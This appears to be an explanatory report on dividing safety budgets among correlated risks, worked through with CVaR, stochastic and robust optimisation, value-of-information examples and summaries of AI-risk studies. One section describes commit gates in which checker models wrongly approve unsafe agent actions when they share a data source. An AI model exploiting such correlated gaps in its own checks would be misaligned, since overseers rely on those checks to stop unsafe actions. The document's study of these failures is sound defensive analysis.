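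Suppose an agency has 10 million dollars to spend. In 90% of years nothing happens. In 8%, break-ins cost 50 million, and in 2%, a common cause defeats many safeguards at once and costs 200 million. Each million spent against break-ins cuts their cost by 4 million, and each million spent against the common cause cuts its cost by 10 million.

| Plan (figures in millions of dollars) | Cost of break-ins | Cost of the common cause | Average over all years | Value at risk, 95% | Average of the worst 5% of years |
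|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on break-ins | 10 | 200 | 4.8 | 10 | 86 |
| Half on each | 30 | 150 | 5.4 | 30 | 78 |
| Everything on the common cause | 50 | 100 | 6.0 | 50 | 70 |

In the last plan the best threshold is 50. Only losses from the common cause exceed it, by 50 million in 2% of years, so the formula gives $50 + 20 \times 0.02 \times 50 = 70$. An agency that minimises CVaR spends everything on the common cause, while one that minimises either the average loss or value at risk spends everything on break-ins. Minimising value at risk leads to this choice because it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the threshold are.

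The recommendation depends on the chosen percentage. If the agency looked at the worst 10% of years, it would spend everything on break-ins again, and the recommendation changes at 7%. The mathematics doesn't help to choose between 5% and 10%. A permanent catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1% makes up only a fiftieth of the worst 5% of years, so someone mainly concerned about extinction would need to look at a much smaller share of years.

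CVaR is estimated from few data points, since the worst 1% of 10,000 simulated years is only 100 years. A simulation that uses a Gaussian copula will probably also contain too few joint disasters. If losses have an infinite mean, CVaR is infinite too. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) uses value at risk and CVaR to choose which AI agents should work together on a task. It proves that its algorithm is nearly optimal, but the proof assumes independence. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (Tewari and Paiva, 2022) allocates a fixed number of daily safety inspections according to expected loss. It gives severe accidents more weight by raising an injury's score tenfold with almost every step in severity, which is simpler than using a tail objective but just as arbitrary.

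### Deciding in two stages

An agency must pay for prevention and for the capacity to respond before it knows what will happen, but it can decide how to use that capacity afterwards. Two-stage stochastic programming builds this order into the calculation. If $x$ is what the agency buys now, at a cost $c(x)$, and $y$ is its response in scenario $s$, the problem is

$$\min_x\; c(x) + \sum_s p_s\,Q(x,s), \qquad Q(x,s) = \min_{y}\,\{\text{cost of } y + \text{harm that remains}\},$$

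where the agency can choose only the responses $y$ that its earlier purchases make possible. To solve it, the planner lists the scenarios, works out the best response in each one for every possible purchase, and picks the purchase with the lowest average total. The earlier example of prevention and preparation was a problem of this kind, small enough to solve by hand.

Correlation matters because incidents that happen together need the same responders. Suppose that in 88% of years nothing happens, in 2% a laboratory accident happens alone, in 2% a computer failure happens alone, and in 8% a common cause sets off both. Each incident costs 100 million dollars, or 20 million if a response team deals with it. A team costs 5 million a year to keep ready and can handle one incident. Spending 3 million on prevention halves the chance of the common cause.

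| Teams kept ready | Expected total without prevention (million dollars) | Expected total with prevention (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| One | 15.4 | 13.6 |
| Two | 14.0 | 15.4 |

The best plan is to buy prevention and one team. Without prevention, a second team is worth buying because when one incident happens, the other usually does too. Prevention makes joint incidents rare enough that the second team is no longer worth buying, though the first still is. A planner who knew only that each incident had a 10% chance, and assumed they were independent, would buy one team and no prevention. The planner would calculate an expected total of 9.8 million, but the actual expected total would be 15.4 million.

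The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of risks and periods. If each of ten kinds of incident may or may not happen in a year, there are 1,024 possible combinations for one year and over a billion sequences for three. *A Quick Estimation of Fréchet Quantizers for a Dynamic Solution* (2025) considers a government that repeatedly divides its budget between investment, public consumption and flood protection. The method replaces the full range of possible flood losses with a few representative values and works backwards from the last period, so that each decision takes the later ones into account.

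Prevention also fits the standard method badly, because textbook stochastic programmes treat the probabilities $p_s$ as fixed and prevention is meant to change them. With two or three preventive options, the planner can solve the problem separately for each, as in the table. With many options, it is easier to define the scenarios in more detail, for example by whether an attacker tries and whether a filter would stop that attempt. The probabilities then stay fixed, and buying the filter changes only what happens in each scenario.

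Attackers make allocation harder still, because they may change their plans when the defences change. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a game to model the defence of a financial system that includes AI agents, with a fixed budget to divide between detecting and preventing attacks. If the attacker's capability is below a threshold, the best plan may include some of each. Above it, the whole budget should go to prevention. The threshold is lower when detection itself adds more to extreme losses, a side effect that planners would miss if they treated attacks as random events. The result comes from a model, not from measurements of a real system, but it is another case where the best allocation is at an extreme.

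### Applications to AI

Few studies apply any of these methods to AI, and none appears to divide a real budget among several AI risks using measured rates of joint failure. Most either select checks within a single system or analyze a theoretical model.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest parallel to the example of A, B and C in a working AI system. AI agents propose actions such as restarting a job or changing who has access to a file, and a "commit gate" decides whether each action goes ahead. The gate can have one or more models check the proposal, read another source of data or pass the decision to a person. Each option has a cost. Two checks that rely on the same outdated copy of the data can easily give the same wrong answer.

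Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of checks on the same proposals. Two different models both approved 62.9% of the unsafe proposals when they read data from the same source, and 22.9% when one of them read an independent source. Across all the pairs, changing the data source reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by only 11. For an agency that wants a screen like C, a second source of information may therefore be a better buy than a second model.

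They then had a program choose among 37 checking plans based on conditions such as the age of the data. It picks the plan with the lowest score, which rises with cost and unsafe actions and falls with safe work done automatically. The penalty for unsafe actions is adjustable. In the final test, the agents carried out unsafe actions on 1.9% of tasks and completed 38.2% safely without human help. With kinds of fault that were new to the program, the unsafe share rose to between 16% and 26%. The checking models were small, and the advantage of an independent source did not reappear when Zheng and colleagues tested the models on financial documents.

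In a separate test with a live database, every plan that relied on checks alone could fail if the data changed after the last check and before the action. When the database itself verified all the conditions at the moment of the change, there were no unsafe results in 216 runs. This design removed the common cause of failure, which no combination of checkers could have done.

*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) sets risk levels for AI in healthcare using constraint programming, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Experts set a limit for each ethical requirement, such as transparency, and rate how strongly each risk affects it. A requirement's score is the weighted average of the risks that affect it. The program looks for risk levels that keep every score within its limit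 while making the lowest risk level as high as possible, to avoid demanding more risk reduction than necessary.

The best of three solvers handled most of the randomly generated test problems within seconds, including some with hundreds of risks. But the problem as stated can be solved without one. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the lowest risk level can never exceed the strictest limit. Setting every risk at that limit meets all the requirements, so it is always an optimal solution. A solver becomes useful once experts add their own conditions, such as a minimum level for a certain risk. The method also leaves out costs, budgets and correlations between risks. It sets targets, and experts still have to choose the measures to meet them.

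*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats an AI laboratory's computing power as the budget and divides it between safety research, capability research and customers during a period of very rapid progress. In its calculations, the laboratory can give up 11.5% of the services it would otherwise sell in that period. Moving the computing power this frees to safety research early in the period did almost as well as the best rule tested, which could also cut capability research. The model assumes that the danger ends with the period, and that safety learning depends on the share of computing power it receives, not the amount.

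Safety funding can also speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a hypothetical intermediary that arranges cooperation between AI laboratories for a fee and spends the proceeds on alignment research. The research has to make systems safe enough before the leading laboratory finds it worthwhile to deploy one. But a share of the funded work, the overlap, also advances capabilities and so brings deployment forward.

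In Kapelko's simpler version, a large enough fund succeeds if the overlap is below a critical value, and otherwise no fund does. In the stricter version, safety builds up over time, and even a small overlap eventually makes a growing fund fail, because the time needed for safety falls only with the square root of the fund's yearly income, while capability work speeds up in proportion to that income.

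In an example with invented figures, a fund of $F$ billion dollars a year makes systems safe enough in $10/\sqrt{F}$ years, and the leading laboratory deploys after $7/(1+F/10)$ years.

| Fund (billion dollars a year) | Years until systems are safe enough | Years until deployment | Safe in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 | No |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 | No |

Only funds between 4 and 25 billion dollars a year succeed. Halving the overlap would raise the upper limit to at least 150 billion, while doubling it would mean that no fund of any size succeeds. In this model, choosing projects with little overlap matters more than raising money. Kapelko proposes funding only projects whose measured link to general capabilities is below a fixed limit, but concedes that some overlap may be impossible to remove and that there is no accepted way to measure it for research on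 the inner workings of AI models. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the overlap for any real fund.

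## Whether the estimates are good enough to optimise

Whether Kapelko's fund succeeds depends on an overlap that nobody has measured. Other ways of dividing a budget have a similar weakness, because they need the chance of each harm, the effect of each measure and the dependence between them, and for AI all of these are largely guesses. Some economists calculate anyway, because even rough numbers might show that society spends far too little. But a calculation gives a guess the same weight as a measurement, and investors who optimised on poor data have often done no better than if they had divided their money equally.

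### How much to spend in total

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a virus that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. Many experts think advanced AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so Jones asks how much it would be worth spending to reduce the danger.

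In his model, people give up a share $s$ of GDP each year for $T$ years, which lowers the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of that period. The chance is

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\, e^{-\alpha s}\right], \qquad \alpha = -T\ln(1-\xi).$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the chance if nobody spends anything, and $\varphi$ is the fraction of that chance that money could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, $\xi$, is the share of the removable part that society would eliminate by spending one year's GDP. In the central case, the chance is 1%, half of it is removable, $\xi$ is 50% and the period is ten years. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 10 million dollars, or 180 times what that person consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year.

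The table shows how the answer moves with effectiveness. The first row applies Jones's formula to a value he doesn't report.

| Removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best spending (share of GDP a year) | Removable risk eliminated by the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 87% |

Below about 15% effectiveness, spending on safeguards isn't worthwhile. Above that, the best share to spend rises with effectiveness and then falls, because a society with very effective safeguards needs to buy fewer of them. Learning that safeguards work better than expected could therefore justify spending either more or less.

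Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The extinction risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable fraction from 0% to 100%, effectiveness from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from 5 to 15 million dollars, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

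The 8.1% is the average of the optimal spending shares for societies that already know their inputs. A society that must pick one share without knowing them should weigh all the cases together, which gives about 12% using Jones's formula and ranges with the period fixed at ten years. This share is higher because overspending where money achieves nothing does less harm than underspending where it works.

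Both figures may be much too high, because the model seems to compare the value of lives, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of one year of spending, although the spending lasts for ten. In the central case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values eliminating all of the removable risk at only about 0.6 of a year's GDP, so society would pay more than twice what complete success is worth. If the cost covers all ten years, the best share of GDP to spend is zero in the central case, 8.3% if the extinction risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%.

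Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model still supports very large spending at those estimates, but not at 1%. However, the formula assumes that the first dollars are only modestly more effective than later ones, so it may miss a few cheap measures that could be worth buying even against a small risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Their planner chooses between a world that grows at 1.75% a year without transformative AI and one that grows much faster but may end at once. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the largest acceptable chance of extinction depends almost entirely on risk aversion, the $\eta$ in Martin and Pindyck's model. It is 45% at $\eta = 1$, 0.28% at $\eta = 1.5$ and about 0.001%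 at $\eta = 2$. Economists regard all three values of $\eta$ as reasonable, so the tolerable risk is uncertain by a factor of about 40,000, in addition to any uncertainty about the actual risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate willingness to pay. At $\eta = 1$, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But their figure is the value of removing the risk completely, and it doesn't show whether any amount of money could do that.

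Neither paper helps an agency divide its budget, because both give only a total. Jones uses "mitigation" for anything that lowers the risk, so his 8% could all go to prevention.

### What 272 experts expect

To divide a total among risks, a planner needs to compare them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

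The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming governments and organisations carry on as now, and once assuming they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks.

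| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Experts expected that pragmatic efforts would reduce the severity of every risk, but they still put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks. Five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

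An agency can't use these falls to calculate returns on spending. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the pragmatic efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies, and nobody estimated what those policies would cost. The largest falls were mostly in risks that started high. These risks could be easier to reduce, or they could only have had further to fall, and we can't tell which from the study. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which measures would work.

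The study also didn't ask how the risks depend on each other. Saeri and colleagues note that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes are probably correlated. If each of the 24 risks had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if they were independent, but 5% if they always happened together. Some of the dependence comes from overlap between the listed risks. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

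The probability levels are also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues concede that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The ranking of the leading risks is no more certain, because the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 28% and contains the estimates for the other three risks in the table.

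### How wrong an estimate can be

A wrong estimate matters only if it leads to a worse plan. In the agency's original example, the best split of 30 million dollars was 20 million on the epidemic and 10 million on break-ins. If the agency moves money in steps of 10 million, that plan remains the best as long as the true chance of an epidemic is between half and three times the agency's estimates.

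Outside that range, the same plan leaves a larger expected loss than necessary. If an epidemic were ten times less likely than the agency thought, the plan would leave an expected loss of 2.4 billion dollars, compared with 1.5 billion if the agency spent everything on break-ins. If an epidemic were ten times more likely, the plan would leave 42 billion, compared with 35 billion if the agency spent everything on the epidemic. Because of diminishing returns, overestimating the likelihood of an epidemic tenfold raises the expected loss by only 60%, and underestimating it tenfold raises the loss by only 20%.

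Real estimates differ by more than that. When Parry and colleagues first asked forecasters about a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

### What investors learned about estimation error

Investors have decades of price records and still struggle with this problem. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, pointed out that optimising a portfolio tends to maximise the effects of errors in the inputs. Suppose ten safeguards would each save 4 million dollars, and the agency's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 million. The safeguard with the highest estimate will appear to save about 7 million on average but will still save only 4 million, so an optimiser will favour the most overestimated option. *An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification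 models* (2018) adds that small changes in the inputs can produce very different portfolios.

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested how much this worsens results. They compared 14 optimising models with dividing money equally among all the assets, using seven sets of market data. They used past returns to choose each model's portfolio and later returns to measure its performance. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

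The result partly reflects the short samples that DeMiguel and colleagues used. *Bounds on Portfolio Quality* (2014) looks at 11 portfolios of American shares from 1927 to 2013. The best mix, chosen with hindsight, returned 0.99 a year per unit of risk, against 0.65 for equal division. But an investor with only five years of data could expect at most 0.57, less than the 0.65 from equal division, which needs no data. Michaud thought optimisation better than many improvised methods, and *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites work showing that a mixture of equal division and an optimised portfolio can do better than either.

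The warning about errors applies even more strongly to AI safeguards, because the agency has no record of returns to learn from. But equal division works less well as a remedy. Because investors can choose among shares, the shares' expected returns stay fairly close, and an equal division seldom contains anything terrible. No market keeps safeguards similarly close in effectiveness, so one may be a hundred times as effective as another, and an equal division would give both the same amount.

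Equal division also depends on how the list separates the risks. Dividing 30 million dollars among the 24 risks in the Delphi study would give each 1.25 million. If the list split its single entry for weapons and cyberattacks in two, they would together get almost twice as much, although the danger would be the same. A small equal share could also be wasted on a measure that needs a minimum scale, such as DNA screening, which achieves little until most suppliers take part.

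A reasonable compromise is to calculate roughly, then divide resources equally among the measures whose estimated values are too close to distinguish. Estimates that are wrong by a factor of three are still good enough to rule out a measure that looks a hundred times worse than the rest, but not to justify giving one risk twice the resources of another because experts put their chances at 12% and 11%.

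### Choosing when the correlation is unknown

Other methods are designed for unreliable inputs. Suppose an existing filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, and the requests that get through cause an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The agency could spend its budget on a second filter, which also misses 10% when tested alone, or on a stockpile of antivirals that cuts the harm by 60%. It could also run the second filter on a random half of requests and buy half the stockpile. Half the stockpile would cut the harm by 45%, because the first doses would go to the people most at risk.

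If the two filters each miss 10% of requests and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, both miss a request with probability $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. The second filter therefore misses a share $0.1 + 0.9\rho$ of the requests that got past the first.

| Plan | Loss if $\rho = 0$ (billion dollars) | Loss if $\rho = 0.35$ | Loss if $\rho = 0.7$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second filter | 1.0 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
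| Stockpile | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Half of each | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Each plan is best at one of the three correlations. If the agency thinks 0 and 0.7 are equally likely, the middle column shows its average losses, so it should buy half of each.

Robust optimisation drops the odds and asks only what range the input could lie in. The agency then chooses the plan whose worst case is least bad:

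$$\min_x \max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(x, \theta),$$

where $x$ is the plan, $\theta$ the unknown input and $\Theta$ its possible range. In the example, this means spending everything on the stockpile, since its loss never exceeds 4 billion. The drawback is that the worst case decides everything. An agency that included a wildly unlikely correlation in the range would plan for it as if it were certain.

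Distributionally robust optimisation is less extreme. The planner starts with estimated odds $\hat P$, considers every set of odds within some distance $\varepsilon$ of them, and prepares for the worst of these:

$$\min_x \max_{P:\, d(P,\hat P) \le \varepsilon} E_P[L(x,\theta)].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is ordinary optimisation. In the example, the agency should keep to half of each if the highest probability it allows for the high correlation is no more than about 56%. If it allows for 60%, the stockpile is best. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* reports that, for investors, the robust portfolio approaches equal division as the ambiguity grows without limit. The same needn't hold for safeguards. In the example, the stockpile's effect is better known than the filter's, so more doubt about the filter leads the agency to concentrate on the stockpile.

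Robust decision making needs neither odds nor a single objective. The planner tests each plan in many possible futures, finds the conditions in which it does badly, and then changes the plan or judges how plausible those conditions are. A common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's loss and that of the best plan for the same future. The mixed plan has the smallest maximum regret in the table. The search also shows that the second filter does worse than the stockpile once the correlation passes one third. Whether the correlation is above one third is much easier to discuss than its exact value. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between the errors of different small models on forecasting questions. That would favour the stockpile, though forecasting questions are a poor substitute for attacks on filters.

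### Paying for information first

The agency could also find out more before it commits itself. The most that any information can be worth is the expected loss of the best plan chosen now, minus the expected loss if the agency could learn the truth before choosing:

$$\min_x E[L(x,\theta)] - E\left[\min_x L(x,\theta)\right].$$

In the example, the correlation is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7, and the best plan without knowing which leaves a loss of 3.9 billion dollars. An agency that knew the correlation would buy the filter in one case and the stockpile in the other, leaving losses of 1 billion or 4 billion, an average of 2.5 billion. Knowing the correlation is therefore worth up to 1.4 billion dollars a year.

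An imperfect test is worth less. One that was right 80% of the time would be worth about 0.8 billion. One that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because the agency would buy half of each whatever the result.

Waiting also has a cost, because if the agency bought nothing during a year of testing, it would bear the full loss of 10 billion instead of 3.9 billion. The benefit of knowing the test results would take more than four years to make up the difference. The agency would do better to buy half of each now and adjust once the results arrive, as long as it can still change its decision.

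The best example of buying information about AI risk is a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the making of a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

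With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through most steps. The result depends on the kind of test, too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based questions from about 5% to over 17%.

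The median forecast in the survey by Parry and colleagues was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed. Virologists were further off than people with good forecasting records. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of a large epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasts moved closer together, but the trial may not be the only reason, because the participants had also seen one another's forecasts.

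The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and a fall of a third would not change the agency's plan, which stays the best as long as its estimate is no more than double the true chance. The opposite result would not have changed the plan either. Forecasters said that if a later trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would put the chance of an epidemic at 0.7%, less than three times the original figure. Only a dramatic result, such as half of all participants succeeding, would have raised their estimate enough, to 1.3%. The trial was therefore of little use for dividing these 30 million dollars, though experts learned a good deal from it. It was more useful to companies deciding how strictly to filter their models.

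METR (2026) reports that the trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people over a year, and that skilled staff are a greater constraint than money. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. It adds that this makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which a company can't do once it has published the model's weights.

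Information about AI also goes out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that bad advice had caused some of the failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. At the first trial's price, two trials a year would cost 3.8 million dollars, about an eighth of the agency's budget. On the figures in the example, the agency would gain more by spending that money on testing whether its filters fail together.
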